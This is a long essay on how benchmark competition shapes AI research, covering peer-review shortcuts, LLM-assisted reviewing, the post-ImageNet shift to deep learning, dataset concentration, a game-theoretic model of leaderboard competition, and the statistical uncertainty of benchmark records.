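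Rogers and Augenstein predicted that naming the shortcuts would not be enough, because people fall back on shortcuts whenever a task is too uncertain. They cite the 2013 AAAI conference on AI, whose organisers told reviewers how to combine their scores to favour exciting but imperfect papers. The reviewers often ignored the instructions.

### How often reviewers still take shortcuts

The best evidence on this comes from *LAZYREVIEW A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (Purkayastha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which cites the organisers' report on ACL 2023, the main NLP conference of that year. In that report, shortcuts of this kind made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with the reviews they received. The figure covers every shortcut on the list, including criticism of a paper's English or lack of surprise, so the share that concerned benchmark scores was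 smaller. Because it is a share of complaints, it does not measure how many reviews contained a shortcut, and authors with a rejected paper have a motive to find one.

Purkayastha and colleagues studied 684 reviews of 476 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review in 2022. From the passages about the papers' weaknesses, they had GPT-4 pick out 1,776 that might be shortcuts. Human readers checked 100 of these and agreed that about three quarters were plausible cases. If that held for the rest, the average review contained nearly two plausible shortcuts. Experts then sorted 500 of the passages by type, and a model trained on their labels sorted the other 1,276.

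The most common type in the part labelled by experts was a demand for extra experiments without a proper reason. Complaints about novelty and language errors came next, and "not state of the art" ranked below all three. "Not state of the art" was more frequent in the part the model labelled. Purkayastha and colleagues suggest that this reflects how quickly the best methods go out of date, though some of the difference could come from the model's labelling.

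This ranking probably understates the pressure to use benchmarks. In one example of an unjustified demand for extra experiments, the reviewer writes "I suggest conducting experiments on more datasets", which is a request for more benchmark scores. The student with the phone program received one objection of each kind, and only the first would appear in the data as "not state of the art".

The labels are also uncertain. Two doctoral students with reviewing experience first sorted 50 passages using the official guidelines, and their agreement was weak (0.31, where 1 is perfect). They could usually tell when a passage was harmless but had trouble deciding which shortcut a bad one contained. Agreement rose to 0.52 after the researchers expanded the descriptions and added examples. An area chair ruling on an author's complaint starts from similar guidelines and will sometimes have the same difficulty.

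All the reviews were written before ChatGPT changed how people write reviews and before authors could formally report a shortcut. Nobody has yet repeated the count on recent reviews, so it isn't clear whether the reporting system has helped.

### What data on acceptances can and cannot tell us

If a top score helps a paper get accepted, we might expect acceptance decisions to reflect that. In *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to predict such decisions. They used 427 submissions to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine learning conference, and trained simple programs to guess each decision from features of the paper. The best program was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for always guessing "reject". One of the program's features was whether the abstract contained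 the phrase "state of the art", and removing that feature lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that reviewers reward records, because the test was tiny. Kang and colleagues write that they set aside 5% of the papers for testing, which would be about 21 papers. Getting one more paper wrong would then lower accuracy by nearly five points, more than the 3.5-point drop. Removing the feature for having an appendix lowered accuracy further, by 5.4 points. A fall in accuracy also shows only that the phrase helped the program to guess, not whether papers with the phrase did better or worse.

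Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) used far more data in *PaperScorer*: 24,888 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and a second set of about 84,000 papers from many conferences. In the second set, they counted a paper as rejected if they could not find it in the proceedings of the conference it was formatted for. Their main models use the whole paper to predict whether it was accepted. They also fitted a logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each feature of a paper a weight $w$. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) in a feature multiplies the predicted odds of acceptance by $e^{w}$.

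| Feature | Weight, ICLR | Weight, many conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the paper | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Mentions an ablation | +0.09 | +0.14 |
| Mentions a baseline | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Mentions a benchmark | −0.01 | +0.03 |

An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. For length, $e^{0.47}$ is 1.6, so a clearly longer paper has about 60% better odds. For the word "benchmark", $e^{-0.01}$ is 0.99, so the odds barely change.

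Benchmarks could still matter to reviewers. The feature records only whether the word occurs anywhere in the paper, so a paper that sets a record on ten benchmarks counts the same as one that criticises benchmarks. More importantly, a requirement that every paper meets cannot predict which papers are accepted. If reviewers rejected every paper without benchmark results, and all authors knew this, every submission would have them and the weight would be zero, just as it would be if reviewers didn't care about benchmarks at all.

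Measuring how much a higher score helps a paper get accepted requires data on the scores that papers report. Suppose the record on the leaflet test is 702 correct answers out of 900. A model that scores 704 and one that scores 700 are almost equally good at reading leaflets, but only the paper reporting 704 can claim the state of the art. If reviewers accepted 35% of papers just above the record and 20% of papers just below it, most of the gap would be due to the claim itself. Neither PeerRead nor PaperScorer includes the scores needed for this comparison. The comparison would also miss projects that researchers abandoned because their scores were too low to submit.

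Kang and colleagues also compared reviewers' overall recommendations with their scores for separate qualities in 275 reviews from ACL 2017. The recommendations correlated most strongly with "substance" (0.59), which the reviewing form defined mainly as the amount of work. The correlation was 0.15 for meaningful comparison with earlier work, 0.08 for originality and 0.01 for soundness. The sample is small and includes only reviews that people agreed to share, but the result fits with the weight on length in the newer data and with the many demands for extra experiments. Reviewers seem to like papers that contain a lot of work, and running another benchmark is one way to add more.

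### Why one objection can matter

A single complaint about a missing score can matter even when a paper has several reviewers, because the margins are narrow. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) studied 75,859 reviews of 19,494 submissions to ICLR 2026, or about four per paper. Reviewers chose an overall rating from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Kitch and Shah assumed that the conference accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, up to its actual acceptance rate of 29%. Under this assumption, about 30% of the decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their rating by one level.

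A paper with ratings of 6, 6, 4 and 4 averages 5. If one reviewer gives it a 4 instead of a 6 because a benchmark is missing, the average falls to 4.5. According to Konan and colleagues, accepted papers that year averaged 5.40 and rejected ones 3.96, so half a point is about a third of the gap between the two groups.

The 30% comes from a model of the review process. Real area chairs read the reviews, can overrule the average, and may well discount an objection that the guidelines forbid. Kitch and Shah also did not measure how often a complaint about benchmarks moves a rating by a whole level. Their result shows that such a complaint could decide many cases if it moved ratings that much.

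Other evidence suggests that many papers are close to the threshold for acceptance. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and Kang and colleagues report that these disagreed on more than a quarter of the papers. Konan and colleagues add that, in this experiment and a repeat in 2021, one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Their own models were fairly accurate on papers with very high or very low ratings but little better than chance on those in the middle. An author with a paper in the middle has little control over which reviewers it gets, but can run one more benchmark.

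### When AI helps to write the review

Language models could reduce or increase reviewers' reliance on shortcuts. They can process a paper in seconds, which makes lack of time less of an excuse for a superficial review, but they can generate the usual objections just as quickly.

Kim and colleagues ran a randomised experiment at ICML 2026. Some reviewers were not allowed to use language models. Others could use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft a review. The policy made almost no difference to acceptance rates, which were 27.0% under one and 26.5% under the other. Reviews under the looser policy were 5.5–7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better.

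The experiment tested the policies, though, and many reviewers did not follow them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. They often blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits. The results therefore don't show what would happen if language models judged the papers, or if nobody used them. Kim and colleagues did not report whether the looser policy changed how often reviewers asked for benchmark results.

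The instructions given to a model that judges papers can reproduce the habits of human reviewers. For *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three freely available models rate 1,500 ICLR papers from 1 to 10 under different instructions. For one set of instructions, they gave 30 human reviews to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had it extract a checklist of what the reviewers looked for. The extracted criteria heavily emphasized familiar complaints such as "missing ablations" and "incremental novelty".

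The models' ratings generally came closer to those of human reviewers with the conferences' official guidelines than with the checklists. With no guidelines, the typical error was between 3.1 and 3.9 points, depending on the model. The NeurIPS guidelines reduced it to between 2.1 and 2.7. The ACL guidelines reduced the error for two of the models but slightly increased it for the third. Even the smallest of these errors is large, because the average ratings of accepted and rejected papers at ICLR have differed by less than two points in most recent years.

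Li and colleagues also tried strict point-scoring, which is close to a benchmark for papers because it replaces judgement with a fixed metric. The model added a point for each good property on the checklist and subtracted one for each bad property, and the total was converted to a rating from 1 to 10. This made agreement with human reviewers worse in every reported comparison. With one model and a checklist drawn from high-quality reviews, the error rose from 3.5 to 4.6 points.

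These protections can easily get lost when the guidelines are shortened. Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the ACL guidelines as short instructions for a model. The rewritten version includes instructions to point out "incomplete experiments" and "missing baselines", but it omits the warnings about state-of-the-art results, extra experiments and closed models. All three models agreed with human reviewers slightly more under this version than under the full guidelines. But agreement with human reviewers is a doubtful goal here, because if people reject papers for not beating state-of-the-art results, a model that copies them will score well for making the same mistake.

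Other uses look more promising. Purkayastha and colleagues had doctoral students rewrite 50 reviews, some using only the official guidelines and others also using labels that marked each shortcut. Judges preferred the labelled rewrites to the guideline-only ones in 70% of comparisons for constructiveness and 75% for following the rules. The test involved only a few students, and the labels came from the researchers' dataset. Kim and colleagues describe a much larger experiment at ICLR 2025, in which 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their reviews, and the reviews became more informative. A similar system could prompt a reviewer to explain why a missing benchmark matters to the paper's claim before the author sees the complaint.

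### A separate track for datasets and benchmarks

Another response is to stop making different types of papers compete with each other. A paper that introduces a dataset has no earlier score to beat, and Rogers and Augenstein write that reviewers routinely rejected such papers just for being about datasets. They proposed giving each type of paper its own acceptance quota and review form, so that nobody would have to compare a new dataset with a record benchmark score.

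In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious conferences in the field, opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. This gave researchers a clearer route to publishing work that builds or examines a test. The track also published criticism of benchmarks, including, in its first year, the paper by Raji and colleagues that compares general benchmarks to Grover's museum.

A separate track changes who judges a new benchmark, but a paper about a new method still goes to the main track, where reviewers can ask for the usual scores. The separate track may even give them more scores to ask for, since each benchmark it publishes is one more that a paper can leave out. Rogers and Augenstein had a related worry about *Findings*, where their own paper appeared. EMNLP created this second-tier publication in 2020 for solid papers that were not accepted to the main conference. They feared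 that reviewers would steer unfashionable work into it and that hiring committees would count it for less. The same could happen to any separate track if committees value it below the main one.

### Did top scores become necessary?

Koch and Peterson's claim that top benchmark scores became necessary for acceptance at the leading conferences is the strongest on this subject, and it is too strong if taken literally. ICML accepted 6,552 papers in 2026, and it has a track for position papers, which argue for a view and generally present no new technical results. Conferences also accept theoretical work, and in the PeerRead data the number of theorems was one of the more useful features for predicting decisions at ICLR.

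An author can also claim the top score in a narrower category. The student with the phone program can't beat 78%, but could report the best result among programs that fit on a phone. With enough categories, many papers can hold a record at once. This makes it easier to satisfy a reviewer who wants a record, and counting the papers that claim the state of the art would be a poor way to judge how hard the requirement is to meet.

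A narrower claim is more plausible: authors who propose a new method for an established task need to report scores on the accepted benchmarks, and are less likely to get their paper accepted if the method scores below the best existing one. The universal use of GLUE in highly cited papers supports the first part, as does the emphasis on performance that Birhane and colleagues found in influential papers. The second part is supported by the complaints from ACL 2023, the reviews from 2022 and rule H5, which would have been unnecessary if reviewers had never rejected papers for missing the record. But this evidence shows only that some reviewers hold a low score against a paper. Without the scores of rejected papers, nobody can say how often that decides the outcome, or whether it happens more at some conferences than at others.

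### The case for letting scores count

Reviewers who ignore benchmark scores have to judge a paper in other ways, which have their own problems. Rogers and Augenstein describe a 1982 study in which two psychologists took 12 published articles, replaced the authors' names with unknown ones and resubmitted them to the same journals. The journals rejected many of them for flaws in their methods. Kang and colleagues cite two later experiments in which reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured men in one and famous institutions in the other.

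Hiding the names helps, but reviewers still weigh a paper's qualities differently, which can affect whether it is accepted. Kitch and Shah studied how ICLR reviewers turned their scores for soundness, presentation and contribution into an overall rating. Some reviewers gave lower overall ratings than others who had given a paper the same three scores. If every reviewer had combined the scores in the way typical of the group, nearly 16% of the decisions would have changed, again under a simplified model of the process.

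A benchmark score gives the author some protection against this. If an unknown student reports 85% on the leaflet test and publishes the code, a reviewer who dislikes the approach has to justify dismissing the result. Scoring also allowed Simon Funk to do well in the Netflix contest under a pseudonym. Reviewers who ignored scores would not necessarily reward better ideas. In the ACL 2017 reviews, recommendations were closely related to the amount of work and almost unrelated to originality and soundness.

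This defence helps an author who wins more than it helps the student whose program gets 74% on a cheap phone, because the benchmark doesn't measure what the student's program is good at. Reviewers' taste also still matters, because somebody has to decide which benchmarks a paper must report. Rogers and Augenstein point out that a focus on accuracy encourages an arms race for training data and computing power, which favours the well-known laboratories that a blind contest was supposed to put on the same footing as everybody else.

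## How does competition for the top score change what researchers work on?

Suppose a doctoral student has one year to spend on the leaflet test, where the best system scores 78%. The student could adjust that system, whose code is public, with an 80% chance of gaining one point. Or the student could try a new kind of program, which has a 10% chance of beating the record by 15 points and will otherwise fall far short. On average, the new program would raise the record by 1.5 points and the adjustment by 0.8, so the field would gain more from the new program. But a student who needs a record in order to publish should choose the adjustment, because it is eight times as likely to produce one.

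Koch and Peterson argue that much of AI research equates the importance of a contribution with state-of-the-art accuracy. The safest career choice in such a field is to reach that accuracy with the least effort, which in practice means making a small change to the current top-scoring model.

Quick feedback probably adds to the incentive. Campolo's short commentary *State-of-the-Art* (2025) quotes the linguist Mark Liberman, who compared benchmark work to gambling and called its repeated cycles of training and testing "addictive". Adjusting a working system can produce a new score within a day, while a new kind of program may take a year to produce one worth reporting. Campolo hypothesizes that researchers therefore aim more at the current best score than at any distant goal, and that when a benchmark saturates, they build a harder one and carry on as before.

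If these arguments are right, we would expect most researchers to work on the leading method and to switch when a different method takes the lead.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The best-known example of such a move is the ImageNet contest, in which programs had to assign the object in a photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and it made an error if all five were wrong. At first, the winning programs relied on hand-designed image features, such as descriptions of edges and textures.

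In 2012 a team of three from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network in the competition. A neural network consists of layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. The Toronto network had an error rate of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The next best team had 26.2%, about the same as the previous year's winner.

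These figures for the first five contests come mostly from the organisers' own account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014):

| Year | Teams | Winner's error | Winner's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | 28.2% | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 4 | 25.8% | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 6 | 16.4% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 24 | 11.7% | Deep neural networks |
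| 2014 | 36 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |

The vast majority of entries in 2013 and almost all teams in 2014 used deep networks. The work changed after the benchmark appeared, as we would expect if benchmarks influence research.

Koch and Peterson describe the Toronto network, now known as AlexNet, as nearly identical in design to one that Yann LeCun built in 1989, but with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. The team could train such a large network because it used graphics chips, developed for video games, and had more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

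The older methods remained useful for a while. The organisers write that one family of hand-designed features performed strongly in every contest up to 2014. In 2013 the winners of a separate task, finding every object in a picture, still relied mainly on hand-designed features and used a network only to adjust the scores.

### The monoculture thesis

Contest entrants are trying to win, so they may switch to a new method sooner and more completely than the rest of the field. Koch and Peterson looked for the same change in ordinary publications. They collected 90,000 papers published at 14 leading AI conferences between 1993 and 2018, and used keywords linked to five approaches to estimate how many papers on each appeared over time.

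Before 2012, different approaches were popular at different times. Decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple questions, were popular in the 1980s and early 1990s. Support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two groups of examples, took over in the mid-1990s. The number of papers on deep learning surged in 2013, while the number on each of the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

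Koch and Peterson call the result an epistemic monoculture. They compare the focus on building ever-larger deep learning models to farming a single crop, which can be very productive but reduces variety.

The field was growing so quickly that the flat lines may only mean that newcomers chose deep learning. If 200 of a field's 1,000 papers are about support vector machines, and the field grows to 5,000 papers with 200 still about them, their share falls from 20% to 4% even if nobody stopped working on them. The counts therefore show where the field grew, but they are weaker evidence that deep learning drew people away from other work.

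The answer also depends a lot on how finely one divides the methods. This data counts deep learning as one approach, although researchers tried several new network designs between 2012 and 2017. The last of these was the Transformer, and Koch and Peterson found essentially no major new designs between then and 2021.

Their interviews give some idea of why people stayed with deep learning. A principal scientist at Apple told them that the path of least resistance was to "keep using the industry approach of adding more data and computation", because this guarantees some improvement, whereas an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. The student reasoned the same way with a much smaller budget. But the scientist works at a company that has to make products, so the reasoning may reflect commercial caution as much as the desire to score well on a benchmark.

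Two other studies measured variety without looking for particular methods. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) sorted the abstracts of AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into several hundred topics. It measured diversity in several ways, including how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were from each other. The study found that diversity had stagnated in recent years. Papers with authors from companies tended to cover a narrower range of topics than academic papers and focused more on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

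Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, compared the words in pairs of papers. They found that computer science papers became more alike between 2015 and 2025, while physics and mathematics papers did not. The rate in computer science was almost constant, though slightly slower after 2021. They also examined the most common technical terms and concluded that computer science was converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI.

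This could happen without AI research itself becoming narrower. If a growing share of computer scientists work on AI, two computer science papers picked at random are more likely to both be about AI and so use similar words. Some of the similarity may also come from format. Bekkerman and colleagues found that much of an apparent fall in diversity in biomedical papers came from standard passages about licences and authors' roles. Computer science papers have also become more standardised, with the share that have an "Experiments" section rising from 31% to 59%.

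Neither study tested whether benchmarks caused the narrowing.

### Was deep learning simply better?

Researchers may have switched to deep learning just because it worked. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), deep learning's winning error rate on ImageNet fell to 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Koch and Peterson mention similar trends on other image datasets and in language research.

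LeCun defended the switch on these grounds in 2017, after two researchers compared deep learning to alchemy in an award speech because so little theory explained it. He replied that rejecting a better-performing method because you don't yet understand it is like looking for your keys under a street light when you know you dropped them elsewhere.

Researchers had competed on benchmarks since the late 1980s, yet several kinds of method flourished together for about 25 years, until 2012, so benchmarks alone probably don't explain why research later narrowed. Koch and Peterson give two reasons for the earlier variety. Data and computing power were scarce, so the rival methods had similar accuracy, and reviewers and theorists also cared about other qualities, such as simplicity and learning from little data. Competition for the top score seems to concentrate research only when one method has a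 clear lead.

AlexNet's win complicates the argument about safe careers. Neural networks had been out of favour since the late 1990s because they were hard to train, so the Toronto team had taken something like the student's risky option. Sceptics were then won over when they saw the public score. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, accepts many of the criticisms of benchmarks but calls ImageNet "inseparable from the deep learning revolution".

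But how good a method looks depends on the tools available. Researchers had worked out many of the key ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, decades before they had the chips and data to use them at scale. Klinger and colleagues cite Sara Hooker's term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins partly because it suits the equipment of its time. A winning method then attracts investment in chips, software and training, which makes it easier to use and harder to abandon. The QWERTY keyboard may have become standard in a similar way. This process could produce a monoculture even in a field without benchmarks.

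Deep learning was also better mainly at what the benchmarks measured. Koch and Peterson point out that large networks need more data and electricity than older methods and are harder to explain. A revised version of their paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a symbiosis between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which deep learning excelled. Because it was hard to see how the networks worked, they became harder to judge in any other way, so the field grew more dependent on benchmarks.

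There is good evidence that the ImageNet result sped up the switch to deep learning. The case that benchmarks then held back the alternatives is much weaker, because graphics chips, company money and deep learning's continued success would also have drawn researchers to deep learning.

It is also unclear whether the field lost anything overall. Koch and Peterson say it is "unanswerable" whether monocultures produce knowledge better or worse than open exploration. They add that the best argument for AI's monoculture may be that it is moving the field closer to its original goal of general intelligence.

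### Fewer datasets from fewer places

Competition also draws researchers towards the datasets that their rivals already use. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured this with records from Papers With Code, a website that tracked which papers used which datasets. Its main analysis covered about 27,000 papers and 133 tasks, such as face recognition.

For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. It is the average difference in use between all pairs of datasets, divided by twice the average use. If $x_i$ is the number of times that papers used dataset $i$, and there are $n$ datasets with an average use of $\bar{x}$, then

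$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The researchers multiplied this by $n/(n-1)$ to correct for small samples. A result of 0 means papers used all the datasets equally, and 1 means they all used the same one. Suppose papers on a task used its five datasets 54, 26, 10, 6 and 4 times. The formula gives 0.48, and the correction raises it to 0.60.

That was the median for all tasks in 2020. By comparison, South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank figures the researchers cite, has an income Gini of 0.63. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they estimated that concentration had risen by 0.113 since 2015.

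Twelve institutions introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. In more than half of the computer vision tasks, at least 72% of papers with a traceable dataset used one made for another task. Only 7.5% of image generation papers tested on data collected for that purpose. New datasets existed for most tasks, but researchers used them less.

The trend was weaker in language research, and whether concentration there rose or fell depended on the choice of statistical model. The records came from volunteers and automatic searches, so they contain errors, and they end before the current generation of language models.

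Koch and colleagues acknowledge that some concentration is useful. Researchers need to work on the same data for a while to find out whether it is any good, and only a few organisations can collect certain kinds, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars. Researchers who share a dataset can also use different methods, and the teams that competed on ImageNet in 2012 used quite different ones. But concentration means that a flaw in a popular dataset affects a lot of work. By the time of the study, two of the eight most-used face recognition datasets had been withdrawn by their creators, one of them over serious ethical violations.

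### Researchers who distrust leaderboards

Rankings can influence even researchers who distrust them. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists (five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers) about leaderboards for language models. All eight were sceptical of the leaderboards, and seven said companies can tailor their models to fixed benchmarks. Sadeghi and colleagues report that all eight still used rankings as a rough guide, for example to narrow down a list of models to try.

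The last finding is hard to reconcile with the rest of the interviews, because five of the eight interviewees had known little or nothing about these leaderboards beforehand. One said, "I've never checked it". When choosing a model, seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and seven relied heavily on trying models themselves. The "paradox" best describes the people who already followed leaderboards.

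The differences between subfields are more informative about competition. All three language researchers said reviewers expected them to compare their work with the state of the art, and one called this "a tradition". The two who studied how people use computers reported no such pressure, and one explained that papers in that area can use older models. The two who worked on computer systems and privacy also reported none, since their colleagues look for things like mathematical guarantees of privacy.

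This suggests that the pressure comes more from a subfield's habits than from anyone's trust in the scores. One interviewee said reviewers had asked why a paper did not use a larger model, which the researcher's university could not afford to run.

Competition can also lead researchers to work on neglected problems instead of copying the leader. Another language researcher looked for subjects that the leaderboards covered badly, because "novel research comes from small areas they're not doing well". The chance of setting a record on a crowded benchmark may be so small that a neglected problem is the safer choice.

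Eight interviews, with one to three people from each subfield, are too few to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited participants through a single Canadian university and personal contacts, and one person conducted and coded all the interviews. But the account of the language researchers agrees with the complaints about reviewers in larger studies.

### Competing on several abilities at once

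The evidence so far, such as publication counts and ImageNet entries, mostly concerns a monoculture of method, in which researchers build systems in the same way. There could also be a monoculture of product, in which companies sell models that are good and bad at the same things. One does not imply the other, since two companies could both use Transformers and still sell models that excel at different things, such as coding and fiction. To find out whether there is a monoculture of product, we need to compare what the finished models can do.

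Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, treat the developers of language models as players in a contest. Each developer divides its investment among several abilities to win as many head-to-head comparisons as it can, after allowing for the cost. With two developers, the payoff of developer $i$ against its rival $j$ is

$$u_i = \sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{i,k}-\theta_{j,k}) - c\Big(\sum_k x_{i,k}\Big)$$

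Here $x_{i,k}$ is what developer $i$ invests in ability $k$, and $\theta_{i,k}$ is the resulting level of ability. The weight $w_k$ is the share of comparisons that test ability $k$, and $c$ is the cost of the total investment. The function $\sigma$ converts a lead in ability into a probability of winning, for example with the Bradley–Terry formula that Arena uses.

One of their examples has two developers and two abilities, which we can call coding and writing. Each ability accounts for half of the comparisons. When Developer A invests $x$ units in coding, it produces a level of $\ln(1+x)$, and the same investment in writing produces a quarter as much. Developer B's returns on coding and writing are the reverse. Each unit of investment costs each developer 1/18.

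Suppose A invests one unit in coding only, and B invests one unit in writing only. A then leads by $\ln 2$ in coding and trails by $\ln 2$ in writing. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and one-third of the writing comparisons, or half overall.

A's gain from investing slightly more in either ability is the product of three numbers: the weight of that ability, the rise in the probability of winning for each extra unit of ability, and the rise in ability for each extra unit of investment. When the probability of winning is $p$, the second number is $p(1-p)$, which is $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{9}$ for both abilities.

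| A's extra investment | Weight | Rise in winning probability | Rise in ability | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/2 | 1/18 | 1/18 |
| Writing | 1/2 | 2/9 | 1/4 | 1/36 | 1/18 |

The rise in coding ability is 1/2 because A has already made the easiest improvements. The gain from investing in coding equals the cost, so A has no reason to invest more or less. A first investment in writing would return only half its cost. The same holds for B with the abilities swapped. Neither developer can gain by changing its plan, so this pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium in which each developer specialises completely.

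If A were half as good at writing as at coding, instead of a quarter as good, the gain from writing would be $\frac{1}{2}\times\frac{2}{9}\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{18}$, which equals the cost. With any smaller difference, A would start to invest in writing too. If both developers were equally good at coding and writing, there would be an equilibrium in which each invests 1.25 units in each ability, so their models would have identical abilities.

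In all of these cases, each developer wins half of the comparisons, just as it would if neither had invested, though users still get better models from the investment.

Shared scoring can pull companies with different strengths towards the same product. In another of the paper's examples, the comparisons favour one ability by 65% to 35%, and the two developers need opposite kinds of investment to improve it. Each developer makes the investment that works for it, and the two end up with almost identical profiles.

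The model assumes that developers want to win as many comparisons as possible, but in practice the publicity often goes to whoever ranks first, which could make competition less stable. Raman and colleagues show that if ability rises in direct proportion to investment, and a small lead is enough to win most comparisons, there may be no equilibrium. Whenever one developer is ahead, the other gains by overtaking it.

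### What has happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues compared the theory with Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026, for 422 models from 59 organisations. They used eight categories, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and following instructions. To isolate each developer's particular strengths, they took its best model's ratings and adjusted them for how good the model was overall and how high ratings in each category were for everyone.

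They found no profile of strengths and weaknesses common to all developers. The average similarity between two developers was −0.048 on a scale from −1 to 1, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the ratings among developers at random. Some developers did resemble each other: Google and Meta were relatively strong in creative writing and weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions. Developers' particular strengths became less pronounced later in the period.

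Developers also improved most where they were furthest behind. The researchers looked at 106 occasions on which one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For every 10 points further the old model trailed the best rival in a category, the new one typically improved by 4.8 points more. Using raw votes, Raman and colleagues estimated that chance would produce about 1 of those 4.8 points, because a model with an unluckily low rating appears to be far behind and its successor then appears to catch up.

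Another of the paper's results is evidence against the idea that developers were chasing the leaderboard. When the researchers separated a developer's own weakness from the strength of its rivals, only the weakness predicted improvement. Between two developers with equally good old models, the one that faced a stronger rival did not improve more. The estimate was slightly negative, but too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Weak abilities may simply be easier to improve, even without a leaderboard.

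The gaps in overall performance shrank as well. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin over the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, and its margin over the 50th by 66%. Some of this could be because Arena lists more models, since a longer list tends to have more of them near the top. But the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so one company releasing many versions of its model can't explain all of it.

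People also spread their use more widely across developers. OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, publishes how much text each model handles. From this data, Raman and colleagues calculated an "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Two developers with half the market each give an effective number of 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.2. The effective number rose to 2.7 times its starting level between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter handles only a small part of all AI use, and it chooses the model automatically for some requests.

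The study does not show that leaderboards caused any of these changes. Raman and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that cause and effect are hard to separate because competition and model development evolve together. Developers can also manipulate Arena rankings, so a higher rating does not always mean a better model.

Their method can't detect a change that all developers make equally. If every developer moved staff from creative writing to mathematics, and all their models improved at mathematics by the same amount, the similarity scores would stay the same, because the researchers remove whatever all developers have in common. Arena ratings would not show the change either, since they measure only how models compare with each other.

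*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* found that many of the benchmarks developers highlight are presented as tests of general knowledge or reasoning but mostly cover science, technology and mathematics, especially mathematics. If developers invest in what they advertise, the whole industry could plausibly neglect the same abilities, even if models keep their individual strengths.

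## When does a rising score stop showing progress?

Competition for the top score helps a field only if higher scores mean better systems. The usual reason to doubt that they do is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart and often quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own version was that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For benchmarks, the law implies that scores may keep rising after systems have stopped improving.

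A rising score can stop showing progress for several reasons, which the law doesn't specify. A system can get the top score by luck. Researchers can tune their systems to one set of questions, or publish only their best results. A test can also measure something other than the ability it is named for, so that higher scores are weak evidence of that ability even when nobody has gamed the test. These problems do different kinds of damage, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

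### Records set by luck

Suppose the pharmacists expand their leaflet test to 1,000 questions, and the best system gets 840 right. Those questions are a sample of everything a patient might ask, and another thousand would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to estimate the size of this effect. If a system gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

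$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{1000}}\approx 0.0116$$

or about 1.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 times as wide on each side, so it runs from 81.7% to 86.3%.

Now a new system gets 845 right and takes the record by half a point. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is larger, about 1.6 points. This figure overstates the uncertainty a little, because both systems answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller therefore recommends comparing them question by question. If only the new system was right on 55 questions and only the old one on 50, the standard error falls to 1.0 point, which is still twice the lead. At this rate of disagreement, it would take about 16,000 questions to establish a half-point lead with the usual 95% confidence.

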